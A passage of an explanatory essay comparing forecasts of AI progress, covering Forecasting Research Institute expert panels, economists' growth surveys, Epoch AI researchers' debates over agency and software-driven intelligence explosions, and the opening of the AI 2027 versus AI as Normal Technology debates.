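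This was partly because the two groups imagined different things. Experts generally took a threefold acceleration to mean that artificial general intelligence had arrived, and expected it to transform energy use. Superforecasters were split on this, and also expected physical barriers and human intervention to prevent the extreme outcomes. The skeptics of 2023 had reacted similarly to a hypothetical steep drop in the computing power AI needs.

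With groups this small, one person's change of mind can shift a median, and participants' answers to several questions differed by orders of magnitude. Only one of the eight experts had a doctorate in computer science. METR calls the results only suggestive.

### The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel

*The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes a much larger survey that the institute had meanwhile started, and reports its first results. Every month, the survey collects forecasts from computer scientists, economists, people in the AI industry, policy researchers, superforecasters and members of the public. A typical early wave had 277 experts, 58 superforecasters and 1,022 members of the public. The panelists explain their forecasts in writing but do not debate them.

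The fourth wave, in November and December 2025, was about AI R&D. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*, the organizers wrote its questions to learn what forecasters thought of the claim that AI-driven improvements in AI will lead to an explosion of capabilities. Most of the published results concern possible economic signs of such a process.

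| Question | Starting point | Median expert forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Best score on the hard problems of LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test | About 7% | 14% in 2026, 33% by the end of 2030 |
| Value of top AI companies per employee | $14.2 million | $20 million by the end of 2030, $32 million by the end of 2040 |
| Share of new hires at 15 top technology companies with a year's experience or less | 7% | 7.8% by the end of 2040 |
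| Three companies, each with at most five full-time employees, worth $10 billion or more apiece | | Even chance by the end of 2032 |
| Capacity of the world's largest data centers | 36 gigawatts (2024) | 92 gigawatts by the end of 2030 |

Automating its research would presumably make a company worth far more per employee, so a forecast rise of about 40 percent in five years suggests that the median expert expected no intelligence explosion by 2030. The experts also gave a 5 percent chance that three of the tiny, enormously valuable companies would exist by the end of 2027. Superforecasters gave similar answers but predicted slightly less data center capacity and a slightly later date for the tiny companies.

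These measures are indirect, so two people could give the same number while disagreeing about whether AI was speeding anything up. In their written explanations, some panelists attributed high valuations and data center construction to a bubble, while others expected AI agents to let companies raise revenue without hiring. Panelists also disagreed about whether AI or the wider economy was to blame for trends in junior hiring.

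Soon after the survey closed, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33 percent on the programming test, a level the median expert had not expected until the end of 2030. As a reader of the institute's post pointed out, the jump was less dramatic than it looks. The test had only 15 problems, and GPT-5.2 solved five. The four best earlier models had each solved one, for a total of three different problems.

Forecasters do not always underestimate AI progress. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* found that the median forecasts for that year were about right on RE-Bench and FrontierMath, a test of difficult mathematics. They were 20 percentage points too low on Cybench, a cybersecurity test, partly because some respondents had not extrapolated from existing trends.

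### The Millennium Prize forecast

A better-known forecast came from the panel's second wave, in August and September 2025. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Wave 2* (2025) gives the median expert's probability that AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, one of the Millennium Prize Problems, seven famous problems in mathematics. That probability was 10 percent by 2027, 20 percent by 2030 and 60 percent by 2040. Superforecasters and the public gave similar figures. Experts differed widely. For 2040, a quarter of them said 30 percent or less and another quarter said 81 percent or more.

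In November 2026, fourteen months after that survey closed, AI helped to prove the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers and one of the seven problems. The 60 percent forecast for 2040 was already above even odds, so the 10 percent forecast for 2027 is more informative. Events with a 10 percent chance sometimes happen, but this forecast underestimated AI progress, as did the one about programming and the earlier tournament's forecast for the Mathematical Olympiad.

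The Clay Institute's rules require at least two years between publication of a solution and the award of a prize. Many of the panelists with low forecasts thought this made an award by 2027 or 2030 almost impossible, however good the mathematics was. Others doubted that AI could do the mathematics. One expert cited the institute's president, who had said in June 2025 that AI was very far from saying anything serious about the prize problems, a judgment that proved wrong within a year and a half.

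The survey never required its participants to answer one another, and their written explanations also show that most did not engage with the other side's evidence. Panelists with high forecasts often cited a statement by the head of Google DeepMind that his company and a team of mathematicians were close to solving one of the problems, later identified as the one about the Navier–Stokes equations of fluid flow. Those with low forecasts mostly left this out or dismissed it, and stressed that mathematicians had solved only one of the seven problems in 25 years. Most of the high forecasters did not respond to that point. The 2023 study had at least required its pairs to summarize each other's views.

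The proof is only indirect evidence in the dispute about an intelligence explosion, because a mathematician or a computer can check a proof step by step, while many ideas in AI research need expensive experiments to show whether they work.

### How forecasts changed without a debate

Unlike the 2023 study, the panel can measure how much forecasters change their minds when nobody organizes a discussion. In the panel's first wave, the Forecasting Research Institute asked how large AI's impact would be by 2040 on a scale devised by the forecaster Nate Silver. Level 7 is a technology of the decade, such as credit cards, level 8 is a technology of the century, such as electricity, and level 10 is comparable to the rise of humans. The institute repeated the question about nine months later, in April and May 2026, and reported the results in *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*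 (2026).

Among the 264 experts and superforecasters who answered both times, the experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89, which cut the difference between the groups by about half. The 2023 question was about catastrophe, so the changes are not directly comparable, but they add to the doubt about how much of the change in 2023 came from the discussions.

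The panel's forecast dates remained far from those in *AI 2027*. The institute defined artificial general intelligence as AI that outperforms a professional at the 90th percentile on at least 90 percent of the useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, for no more than five times the cost. The median expert gave an 80 percent chance that most panelists would agree before 2100 that such AI existed. Assuming they would agree by then, experts gave a median year of 2050 and superforecasters gave 2047.

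Superforecasters were more optimistic about software than experts were. They expected AI to complete eight-hour programming tasks with 80 percent success by 2028, and experts expected this by 2030. Both groups thought AI would complete tasks of about three and a half hours at the same success rate at the end of 2026, up from an hour and a half when the survey opened. Before the survey closed, METR had measured just over three hours for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model.

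### The dispute over a 23 percent chance

In the panel's first wave, panelists read three scenarios for AI at the end of 2030. In the slow scenario, AI is a capable assistant that can handle about half of the freelance programming jobs that take a person a day. In the rapid scenario, it does years of research in days or weeks and outperforms any human software engineer. The institute announced that the average expert gave the rapid scenario a 23 percent chance, which caused an argument about whether the institute had measured probabilities at all.

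The survey question was instead what percentage of panelists would choose each scenario, at the end of 2030, as the best match for the progress that had occurred. In the forum post *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel" survey*, Yarrow Bouchard (2025) pointed out that a share of votes is not a probability. Someone who thinks 30 percent of the panel will choose "slow" should answer 30, whether they are 51 percent or 99 percent sure.

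The share of votes a forecaster expects "rapid" to receive can differ considerably from the probability they give to rapid progress. Suppose a forecaster gives rapid progress a 10 percent chance, and expects 80 percent of the panel to choose "rapid" if it happens and 10 percent to choose it if it does not. The expected share of votes is then 0.1 × 80 + 0.9 × 10, or 17 percent, compared with the forecaster's probability of 10 percent.

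Connacher Murphy, first author on the panel's report, defended the format on the grounds that a later vote lets the institute score forecasts and reward accuracy. At first, Murphy agreed only to add that the figures referred to the best-matching scenario. After the blogger titotal also took up the criticism, the institute reworded the report, which now states that the average expert expects 23 percent of panelists to choose the rapid scenario. Nobody can convert that figure back into the experts' probabilities, and some panelists may have misread the question and answered a simpler one. The later question about general intelligence avoids the problem by asking for the probability that a majority will agree.

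Bouchard also objected that even the slow scenario was ambitious. It includes household robots that can load a dishwasher, and no scenario describes AI progress nearly stopping, so the choices might lead people to expect more progress. Murphy replied that "best match" covers slower outcomes and that some panelists thought the slow scenario had already arrived. Bouchard's objection also applies to the institute's next large study, which used similar scenarios but did collect probabilities.

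### Growth with and without rapid progress

Karger, Kuusela and colleagues surveyed 69 economists, 52 AI experts from companies and policy organizations, 38 superforecasters and 401 members of the public between October 2025 and February 2026 for *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (2026). The survey took eight hours on average. Only about 3 percent of the invited economists and AI experts completed it, and the researchers reweighted the economists' answers to make them more representative.

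In the rapid scenario, by 2030 AI does most cognitive and physical tasks better than people, and as cheaply and reliably as people do them now. Autonomous AI researchers compress years of work into months or days. The scenario covers only what AI can do, so participants had to judge for themselves how quickly it would be adopted. Economists gave the scenario a 14 percent chance on average, and superforecasters gave it 12.6 percent.

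The table shows each group's median forecast of annual growth in the US economy, which had averaged 2.4 percent over the previous five years.

| Group | 2025–2029, all things considered | 2025–2029, rapid scenario | 2045–2049, all things considered | 2045–2049, rapid scenario |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Economists | 2.5% | 3.3% | 2.5% | 3.5% |
| AI experts | 2.5% | 3.7% | 3.0% | 5.3% |
| Superforecasters | 2.5% | 3.7% | 2.5% | 4.0% |
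| Public | 2.4% | 3.5% | 2.8% | 4.5% |

The forecasts for 2025 to 2029 are a poor guide to the effects of very capable AI, because most of that growth would come before AI reached the level in the scenario. The forecasts for the later period are a better guide, and in those the economists expected rapid progress to add only one percentage point to annual growth. By 2050 that would make the economy about 25 percent larger than in their main forecast. But the resulting growth rate of 3.5 percent has many precedents, and no group's median was close to the 30 percent a year that appears in some writing on explosive growth. Erdil and Besiroglu, by contrast, have given explosive growth about even odds by 2100 if developers build AI that can broadly replace human labor.

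The economists' reasons resemble Narayanan and Kapoor's. They most often argued that diffusion takes time, as it did for electricity, cars and personal computers. They also cited an aging population, trade wars, and shortages of energy, chips and data centers. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's summary of *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (2026), respondents with the highest growth forecasts for 2030 tended to expect scientific breakthroughs large enough to outweigh these obstacles.

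The economists' forecasts had wide uncertainty around the medians. Under rapid progress, their typical 80 percent range for growth in the late 2040s ran from 1 to 7 percent. Karger and colleagues also suggest that participants may have kept their forecasts too close to past values because the survey prominently displayed historical data beside each question.

### Where the economists disagreed

Economists might differ about future growth because they disagree about how AI will develop, or about what effects the same AI would have. Tom Cunningham argued in 2025 that they disagree mainly about how AI will develop. Karger and colleagues tested this by splitting up the variance of the economists' forecasts, a measure of how widely the possible growth rates are spread around their average.

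The researchers first fitted a bell curve to each economist's low, middle and high forecasts, once for growth overall and once for growth in the rapid scenario. From these two curves and the economist's probability of rapid progress, they calculated the average and spread of growth if progress was not rapid, treating the slow and moderate scenarios as one. They dropped economists whose answers were inconsistent. They then pooled the results, as if choosing a scenario at random according to its probability, then an economist, and then a growth rate from that economist's forecast for the scenario. Growth rates drawn this way vary for four reasons, and the shares below add up to the total variance.

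| Source of variation in growth forecasts | 2030 | 2050 |
|---|---|---|
| Each economist's own uncertainty about growth within a scenario | 78.7% | 75.3% |
| Disagreement between economists about growth within a scenario | 16.1% | 19.4% |
| Each economist's own uncertainty about which scenario will happen | 4.9% | 5.0% |
| Disagreement between economists about which scenario will happen | 0.3% | 0.3% |

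Karger and colleagues compared the second and fourth rows to find the source of disagreement. Disagreement about growth within a scenario contributed about fifty times as much as disagreement about which scenario would happen. Contrary to Cunningham, they concluded that economists disagree much more about the effects of capable AI than about the pace of AI progress.

The arithmetic behind the last row makes this conclusion narrower than it sounds. Disagreement about the scenario contributes:

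variance of the economists' probabilities of rapid progress × (average growth if rapid − average growth if not)²

The published figures for 2030 imply that average growth differs by about one percentage point between the scenarios, and that the probabilities have a standard deviation of about 0.08. Disagreement over the probabilities therefore contributes about 0.08² × 1², or 0.0064, to a total variance of about 2.2. If the economists had expected rapid progress to add ten percentage points to growth, the same disagreement would contribute 0.64, more than the 0.36 that actually comes from disagreement about growth within a scenario.

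So the figure in the last row is small largely because these economists think that even rapid AI progress would change growth very little. They do disagree about how likely such progress is, since a quarter of them gave the rapid scenario a probability of 6.7 percent or less and another quarter gave it 20 percent or more. The same disagreement would lead to much larger differences in growth forecasts among people who expect an explosion to transform the economy. Cunningham could therefore be right about the dispute between AI company leaders and economists even if he is wrong about disagreement among economists.

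The method may also have counted some disagreement about AI as disagreement about economics, since two economists can imagine different AI systems when they read the same scenario. Karger and colleagues acknowledge this but think the effect is limited, because participants who departed from the scenario usually did so in the same way, by assuming faster progress in cognitive work and slower progress in robotics. Combining the slow and moderate scenarios has a similar effect, though probably a small one, since the economists' median growth forecasts for the two were only 0.6 points apart.

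A comparison with the monthly panel supports their conclusion. Panelists who answered a shorter version of the survey in February 2026 gave the rapid scenario a higher probability than participants in the main study had, but their economic forecasts were about the same.

The first row of the table also implies that if these economists debated growth until they all agreed, they would remove at most about a sixth of the variance in their forecasts for 2030. Most of the rest is uncertainty that each economist already expresses in their own forecast.

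## The debates among Epoch AI researchers

Epoch AI, where Ege Erdil worked before he co-founded Mechanize, measures trends in computing power, algorithms and AI companies' revenue. Its researchers could all use these measurements, yet their forecasts differed by decades. In March 2025, Erdil and his colleague Matthew Barnett discussed why on Epoch AI's podcast, *Epoch After Hours*. Barnett said Erdil's forecast dates were the latest at Epoch, and described himself as close to the earliest.

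### Their forecasts

Each gave figures mainly for the milestones he cared about, so the comparison has gaps. The table uses the transcript that Epoch AI published.

| Milestone | Erdil | Barnett |
|---|---|---|
| Economic growth above 5% a year for a couple of years running | About 35 years away | 10 to 15 years away |
| AI capable enough to produce growth of 30% a year | No figure | 10 to 15 years away, or less |
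| Actual growth of 30% a year | No figure | About 20 years away, or slightly more |
| AI able to do any job that a person could in principle do remotely | About 30 years away | No figure |
| AI on a par with the human brain by 2030 | 15% chance | Higher, but no figure |

Barnett predicted that 30 percent growth would come later than the AI that could produce it because he was only 70 to 80 percent sure that cheap AI as good as people at everything would cause such growth. Erdil's dates are approximate. In *AGI is Still 30 Years Away*, his interview with Patel the same year, he expected AI to do all remote work around 2045, about ten years earlier than he had told Barnett.

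Even Erdil expected much more from AI than many economists did. He guessed that without AI, economic output in 2030 would be about 5 percent lower. He contrasted this with the economist Daron Acemoglu's well-known estimate that AI would add about half a percent over ten years.

Erdil had brought his date for remote work forward by about ten years since a 2023 dialogue with Daniel Kokotajlo, mainly because AI companies' revenue had grown faster than he expected. Barnett asked why he did not adopt even earlier dates, since a forecaster who keeps revising in the same direction should anticipate the next revision and make it now. Erdil answered that he had changed his mind too few times to infer a bias. Later in the conversation, he said OpenAI's GPT-4.5 had moved him the other way, because it was less impressive and more expensive to run than he had expected.

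Part of the gap between their forecasts predated this evidence. Before studying AI, Erdil might have said that 30 percent growth was 200 years away, while Barnett would have said it would come in the late 21st century. Both suspected that they had started from different views and reacted similarly to the same news.

### Agency and specialized skill

Erdil's late dates depended on what he called agency, the ability to make a plan, carry it out and adapt it when something unexpected happens. In five years, AI had gone from worse than nearly all human programmers to among the best in programming competitions, but he saw much slower progress in agency.

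Both men explained the difference with Moravec's paradox, which holds that tasks people find easy are often hard for machines. Evolution has had a very long time to improve the abilities everyone needs, so engineers have more to match. Erdil added that a narrow range of human ability at a task suggests that evolution has already optimized it, though he conceded that this rule has exceptions. Barnett's example was assembling IKEA furniture, which most people can do about equally well. In chess, by contrast, human ability varies widely among brains of about the same size, and taking a program from club player to world champion required roughly a 100,000-fold increase in computing power and software efficiency combined.

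Erdil's evidence that AI lacked agency came from games and puzzles. Anthropic's Claude needed about 72 hours to get out of one cave in a Pokémon game, although it could have told a stuck player what to do. Erdil also described two puzzles devised by Colin Fraser, who writes about the limitations of language models. In one, a single file in a numbered series contains a password, and opening a file costs a dollar. If a file is empty, every file with a lower number is empty too. The password must therefore be in the last file, because if that file were empty, all the others would be too. Reasoning models opened files at random. In the other puzzle, the password is worth three dollars and could be in any of ten files. The models usually played, although the best choice is not to, since finding the password costs more than five dollars on average.

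Barnett accepted these examples and had seen similar behavior in Operator, OpenAI's web-browsing agent, which kept going in circles. But he expected developers to solve this class of problem within a few years. In about a year, models had gone from little better than guessing to beating human experts on GPQA, a test of graduate-level science, and they had mastered other benchmarks just as quickly. Erdil thought it would take longer. Each time models solved one puzzle, he argued, they failed another that was no harder for a person, so the number solved did not show how many remained.

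Erdil said he would be persuaded by a rapid, clear improvement on an agency benchmark he trusted, or by models becoming competent at unfamiliar games for which they had seen no walkthrough. Later results listed in Epoch AI's *The future of AI* are mixed. In April 2026, Jean-Stanislas Denain and Alexander Barry found strong evidence of acceleration on three of four measures of AI capability, driven by reasoning models. In July, Benjamin Ou and Greg Burnham reported that leading models did not improve over 30 games of the board game Earthborne Rangers and scored far below expert players. The board game is closer to Erdil's test, but it is only one game, and a model could be good at planning but poor at learning from practice.

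### How much is left to solve

Barnett argued for earlier dates partly by counting the domains AI had already mastered. By his count, AI mastered games such as Go in the late 2010s and language in the early 2020s, and was mastering mathematics and reasoning in the middle of the decade. If only three or four such domains remained, AI would master them in 10 to 15 years at the same pace.

Erdil replied that those successes had come with about a billionfold increase in computing power. He expected only about another thousandfold increase by 2030, followed by a slowdown as the cost became too great. That might be enough for one more success, which might not be agency. Barnett called this a very good point, but he did not change his dates, even though it weakened his extrapolation.

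They also disagreed about whether anyone can know how many domains remain. Erdil said that a person in 2010 could equally have believed that only one or two problems were left, because some abilities become visible as obstacles only after AI has acquired the ones people were already worrying about. Barnett suggested that the remaining abilities might be worth little until AI has all of them, in which case its modest economic effect so far would be weak evidence of how close it is to having them. Erdil agreed that nobody should extrapolate the economic effect in a straight line.

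Barnett thought the most important missing ability was keeping track of a task over a long time, because most jobs depend on accumulated context. Erdil thought solving that could be worth trillions of dollars a year but would not cause explosive growth, since models also failed at short tasks like the password puzzles.

Barnett thought much of the disagreement depended on transfer learning, which is how far training on one kind of task improves performance on others. Erdil saw a more than 80 percent chance that a trillion tokens, or fragments of text, showing models carrying out plans could be enough to turn the models of the time into competent agents, but nobody had such data. Barnett proposed recording people at work and then using reinforcement learning, in which a model practices and developers reward its successes. Erdil called this probably the most promising approach he could see,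 but he did not know what it would cost.

Barnett and Erdil agreed on much of the reasoning behind their forecasts. Both thought the next five years were the most likely five-year period for a transformation, because computing power would be growing fastest then. Barnett said he accepted all the limitations Erdil described but still expected developers to fix them. Erdil had no trend in agency to extrapolate, so he relied on a broad guess about how much computation evolution had needed, which left late dates quite plausible.

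### Researchers or a workforce

Erdil and Barnett agreed on what would transform the economy. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, has described future AI as a "country of geniuses in a data center". In Epoch AI's *Most AI value will come from broad automation, not from R&D*, Erdil and Barnett argued that AI doing the work of ordinary workers would matter more than AI geniuses.

They first considered how much research has contributed to growth. Labor productivity in the United States rose by about 1.9 percent a year from 1988 to 2022. Private research accounted for about 0.2 percentage points of this, and they estimated that private and public research together accounted for about 0.4 points, or a fifth. Investment in equipment and buildings accounted for about half of the growth. American employers spend about 20 times as much on all labor as on research labor.

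Erdil and Barnett thought broad automation could still cause explosive growth because it turns labor into something a society can accumulate. Companies can invest part of their output in more machines and AI workers, which produce more output to invest, but they cannot increase the number of human workers this way. A larger economy also makes more discoveries through ordinary production, and Erdil and Barnett expected these increasing returns to scale to raise growth to perhaps ten times today's rate or more.

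They also argued that research would be among the later jobs to be fully automated. A US government survey lists 14 tasks for medical scientists, and they judged that only six of these require abstract reasoning alone, and that only one of those six was among the five most important. In their view, by the time AI could do everything a researcher does, it could do most other jobs.

These arguments are better evidence about where AI's economic value will come from than about whether there will be an intelligence explosion. Research may contribute a fifth of productivity growth when trained researchers are scarce, but we can't infer from that what a thousandfold increase in research effort would do. AI researchers also do most of their work on computers, unlike medical scientists, who handle tissue samples. Erdil also argued that a company would give up a great deal of revenue if it kept its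 AI systems in a data center doing research. But a company that believed in recursive self-improvement might accept that loss for a year or two.

### When software improvements speed up

An explosion driven by software alone requires AI researchers to find improvements faster than improvements get harder to find. Economists express this with the returns to research effort, r, which is the number of times software efficiency doubles when cumulative research effort doubles. Once AI does all the research, successive doublings of efficiency come faster if r is above 1 and more slowly if it is below 1.

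Epoch AI's *Do the Returns to Software R&D Point Towards a Singularity?* derives the condition from a model by the economist Charles Jones:

growth rate of A = θ × A^(−β) × E^λ

Here A is software efficiency, E is research effort at a given moment and θ is a constant. The exponent β measures how quickly ideas get harder to find, λ measures how much more a larger research force achieves, and r is λ/β. When AI does all the research on a fixed stock of chips, doubling the software's efficiency doubles the number of AI researchers the chips can run. E then rises in proportion to A, and the growth rate depends on A^(λ−β), so growth speeds up over time only if λ is greater than β, that is, if r is greater than 1.

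Suppose λ is 1, so twice as many researchers do twice as much work in a month, and the first doubling of efficiency takes a year. If r is 1.2, cumulative effort has to grow by a factor of 2^(1/1.2), or 1.78, for each further doubling, so each doubling takes 1.78 times as much work as the one before. But each doubling also doubles the number of researchers, so the next one takes only 1.78/2, or 0.89, times as long. If r is 0.8, each doubling takes 2^(1/0.8), or 2.38, times as much work as the one before, and 1.19 times as long.

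| Doubling of software efficiency | Months needed if r = 1.2 | Months needed if r = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| First | 12.0 | 12.0 |
| Second | 10.7 | 14.3 |
| Third | 9.5 | 17.0 |
| Fourth | 8.5 | 20.2 |
| Fifth | 7.6 | 24.0 |
| Total for ten doublings, about a thousandfold improvement | 75 | 295 |

With r at 1.2, doubling times shrink so that the equation reaches infinite efficiency after about nine years. Physical limits would intervene before then, but this is where the word "singularity" comes from. An r above 1 does not by itself imply the speed in *AI 2027*, which depends as much on the pace at the moment of full automation as on whether progress then accelerates. Ten doublings take more than six years if the first takes a year, and about six months if the first takes a month.

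Epoch's researchers had their best data for Stockfish, an open-source chess program whose developers record the gain from every update. They converted those gains into equivalent amounts of computing time and compared them with the number of tests the developers had run. Their estimate of r was 0.83, with a standard error of 0.15, so the true value could easily be above or below 1. For computer vision, reinforcement learning and two kinds of mathematical problem-solving software, their central estimates were above 1, but each relied on a single average rate of progress and a count of people publishing research. For the US economy as a whole, they estimated an r of only 0.25.

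Even the chess figure is an imperfect guide, because it uses tests to measure research effort. Running tests takes computing power, so the figure cannot show what more thinking would achieve without more chips.

### Whether researchers can do without more chips

Erdil's main objection to a research-led explosion was that research requires experiments as well as thinking. He doubted that a hundred times as many researchers in 2010 could have discovered the transformer, the design behind today's language models, and foreseen how well it would work. A rival design was popular in 2014 but later almost disappeared, and he thought only experiments could have revealed which was better. If discoveries depend mostly on experiments, a shortage of chips to run them will soon limit what additional AI researchers can discover.

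He and Barnett granted that if research effort were the only input, a software-only singularity would be about as likely as not. They thought it unlikely, partly because, as Besiroglu told Patel, computing power for AI experiments and the efficiency of AI software had grown in step, each three- to fourfold a year. They also pointed out that programmers had automated much of their own work over the decades without dramatically accelerating research. That history is weak evidence about full automation, because when only some tasks are automated, the steps that still need people limit the overall gain (Amdahl's law).

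How much chips limit research depends on the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily one input can replace another. If it is below 1, a shortage of one input eventually limits output however much there is of the other. No good estimate existed for AI research, so Erdil and Barnett cited an estimate of 0.7 for labor and capital in American manufacturing. At that value, they wrote, a software-only singularity would fizzle out before efficiency had improved tenfold.

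Forethought, a research organization that studies the transition to advanced AI, examined this argument in Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?*. The economists' formula, with equal weight on each input, is:

speed of research = [½ × (researchers)^ρ + ½ × (computing power)^ρ]^(1/ρ)

All quantities are multiples of today's, and the elasticity is 1/(1 − ρ). When ρ is negative, the term for researchers shrinks toward zero as their number grows. If computing power stays at today's level of 1, the speed cannot exceed (½)^(1/ρ), even with unlimited superintelligent researchers. If ρ is −0.2, an elasticity of 0.83, the limit is 2^5, or about 30 times today's speed. At the manufacturing elasticity of 0.7, the limit is about five times today's speed.

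A small difference in elasticity therefore determines whether research speeds up modestly or completes decades of work in a year. The formula may also be unreliable over such a large range. Because it treats the inputs symmetrically, it implies that today's researchers could never work more than 30 times faster, however many chips they had. If applied when AI researchers had almost no computing power, it would have set a similarly low limit on the gains from more chips.

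Another reply to Erdil is Patel's optimistic case, that better software reduces the compute needed to run both experiments and AI researchers. It fails if useful experiments have to be nearly as large as the biggest models, because developers tend to use any compute they save to make those models bigger.

In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu (2025) tried to estimate the elasticity for AI research itself. They fitted two versions of the formula to data they had assembled on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024. Three months later, in a newsletter for Epoch, Ho and Whitfill wrote that the whole debate relied on less reliable data and assumptions than most people realized. Counts of published papers miss ideas that come from other fields, and data on a few companies leave out research done elsewhere. They concluded that experiments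 were the best way to make progress.

Phil Trammell, Epoch's head of economics, later argued in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* (2026) that an r above 1 does not guarantee an explosion even if chips are plentiful. A million researchers help only if they can divide up the work, avoid duplicating it and combine the results, and some experiments have to wait for earlier ones to finish. Erdil had made a similar point to Barnett, saying that two people thinking for one day achieve less than one person thinking for two days.

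In Trammell's model, the usual result holds if the tools for coordinating research improve at least as fast as the supply of researchers grows. If the tools improve somewhat more slowly, the explosion is slower. If they improve more slowly still, growth may speed up once without continuing to accelerate. He still thought automating research would probably produce a technological explosion.

His experiment would give increasingly large groups of AI agents the same problem, such as making a small language model cheaper to train, and a fixed time to work on it. Researchers would look for the group size at which extra agents mostly repeat one another's work, and check whether better coordination tools change it. Repeating the trial with the same number of agents but different numbers of chips would also test Erdil's objection.

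### Sevilla and Edelman look to 2040

In September 2025, two other Epoch researchers, director Jaime Sevilla and head of data and trends Yafah Edelman, recorded a conversation in which they extended current trends to 2040. According to Epoch AI's transcript, they described the course of events they considered most likely.

The researchers agreed on most of what would happen by 2030. They expected the largest training run to use about a thousand times as much computing power as the largest in 2025. AI would write nearly all code, carry out simple computer tasks reliably and earn its developers hundreds of billions of dollars a year. American economic growth might double to 4 percent. They also expected AI to have done most of the work of solving one famous problem in mathematics or physics, and one of them would not have been very surprised if it solved the Riemann hypothesis within five years.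 AI helped prove the hypothesis fourteen months later, in November 2026.

The two speakers disagreed only slightly about this period. One expected experienced engineers to keep reviewing AI's code, because companies would worry about software that nobody understood. The other thought reviewers would soon stop finding mistakes and give up looking. The second speaker also expected useful new abilities to spread within a year or two, perhaps within months, since millions of people already had ChatGPT on their phones. Narayanan and Kapoor would call this deployment rather than diffusion.

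One researcher expected all cognitive work to be automated in 2034 and the other in 2035, with 90 percent ranges running from 2027 to 2045 or 2050. They thought this could raise economic growth to 10 percent a year. Much faster growth would probably require robots, because only about 30 percent of Americans' working time goes to tasks that can be done entirely remotely. They thought there might be hundreds of millions of robots by 2038, but they did not trust their forecasts from 2040 onward.

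The researchers named three central points of disagreement about the years after 2035: how quickly companies can build robots, how much faster science advances with more scientific labor, and how much more an AI can achieve by being far more intelligent than people.

The clearest change of mind in either conversation came in the second, when one speaker suggested that a thousand times as many researchers could advance science by a decade or two very quickly. The other found even a decade of progress in one year hard to believe, and the first lowered the estimate to perhaps three years on average, with a decade in a few fields. Both guessed that replacing everyone with people as brilliant as the mathematician John von Neumann might make progress about twice as fast, not a hundred times. They based this on intuition and said they were very unsure.

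Their forecast also depended on a premise they shared with Erdil and Barnett, that better algorithms come mainly from large experiments. If so, slower growth in computing power also slows algorithmic progress. One of them said that if the premise were false, automating AI research would lead to superintelligence almost immediately, and the ending of *AI 2027* would look basically correct.

These are the dates considered most likely, like the one in the title of *AI 2027*, so they are not directly comparable with Erdil's and Barnett's medians. One of the two said their own median was perhaps a decade later than the story they had told.

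### Whether shared data brought colleagues closer

Erdil estimated that his dates differed from those of his colleague Barnett by a factor of about three, and from Kokotajlo's by a factor of about ten. But Barnett thought he was about as far from Amodei as from Erdil, although he shared an employer and a body of data only with Erdil.

The four Epoch researchers agreed much more about how progress happens. All of them thought computing power was the main driver, and none thought a research-led explosion was the most likely outcome. Shared evidence may explain this agreement, but so may hiring, since a group that studies trends in computing power is likely to attract people who already think this way. Erdil and Barnett have both since left, and Sevilla doubted that all of his remaining colleagues would accept the forecast he had made with Edelman.

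Erdil and Barnett agreed mostly on subjects that Epoch had measured, such as the growth of computing power and when it would have to slow down. They differed most over agency, where Erdil knew of no trend to extrapolate.

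## The 2025 debates between the authors of AI 2027 and AI as Normal Technology

Erdil and Barnett shared an employer and a set of measurements. *AI 2027* and *AI as Normal Technology* had less in common, and they differed on the present as well as the future, including how widely people were already using AI.

Eli Lifland and Daniel Kokotajlo, who co-wrote *AI 2027*, held several one-on-one debates in 2025 with Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, who wrote *AI as Normal Technology*. On May 6, Americans for Responsible Innovation, an AI policy nonprofit, hosted Lifland and Kapoor for a live online debate, which its staff member McKenna Fitzgerald moderated. MacKenzie, in *Live Debate*, announced the question as whether a leap to superhuman AI was imminent or whether treating AI as humanlike distorted public understanding. The blogger dkalish summarized the discussion in *Existential and/or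 Normal Technology*. Kokotajlo and Narayanan spoke for about 70 minutes on the Limitless Podcast, whose hosts, Ryan Sean Adams and David Hoffman, let them question each other at length. The recording also appeared on June 4 as Bankless' *AI DEBATE* (2025). Kokotajlo and Kapoor also debated that year, and in June 2026 they appeared together before a live audience on Hard Fork, The New York Times' technology podcast.

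In the summer of 2025 the AI Futures Project, the organization behind *AI 2027*, also published a long written reply to its opponents, *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*. Narayanan and Kapoor, who attributed the reply to Scott Alexander, responded in their September guide but declined to answer point by point because they felt it mostly talked past them. They preferred moderated conversations and had taken part in eight to ten over the previous year. One of Narayanan's was with Ajeya Cotra, who forecasts AI progress and was then working at the foundation Open Philanthropy. Asterisk published their dialogue as *Does AI Progress Have a Speed Limit?*.

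### How fast people adopt AI

In their original essay, Narayanan and Kapoor drew on a list of about 50 uses of machine learning to make decisions about individuals, such as predicting whether a defendant will reoffend. Most relied on statistical methods that were decades old. They argued that safety was a major reason, because it is hard to foresee how a complicated model will fail. One tool for detecting sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection, did well in its developer's tests but missed two thirds of cases in hospitals. They expected adoption in high-stakes work to remain slow.

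The AI Futures Project answered that these examples came from an earlier kind of AI, which a hospital or court had to buy, install and train its staff to use, whereas a doctor can now just open a chatbot. It cited a study in which 76 percent of doctors used ChatGPT for clinical decisions, and another in which the share of legal professionals using AI rose from 19 to 79 percent in a year. Alexander, a doctor in the San Francisco Bay Area, thought the first figure matched what he saw among colleagues. On this view, the most aggressive users set the pace of adoption and the most cautious have little effect on it.

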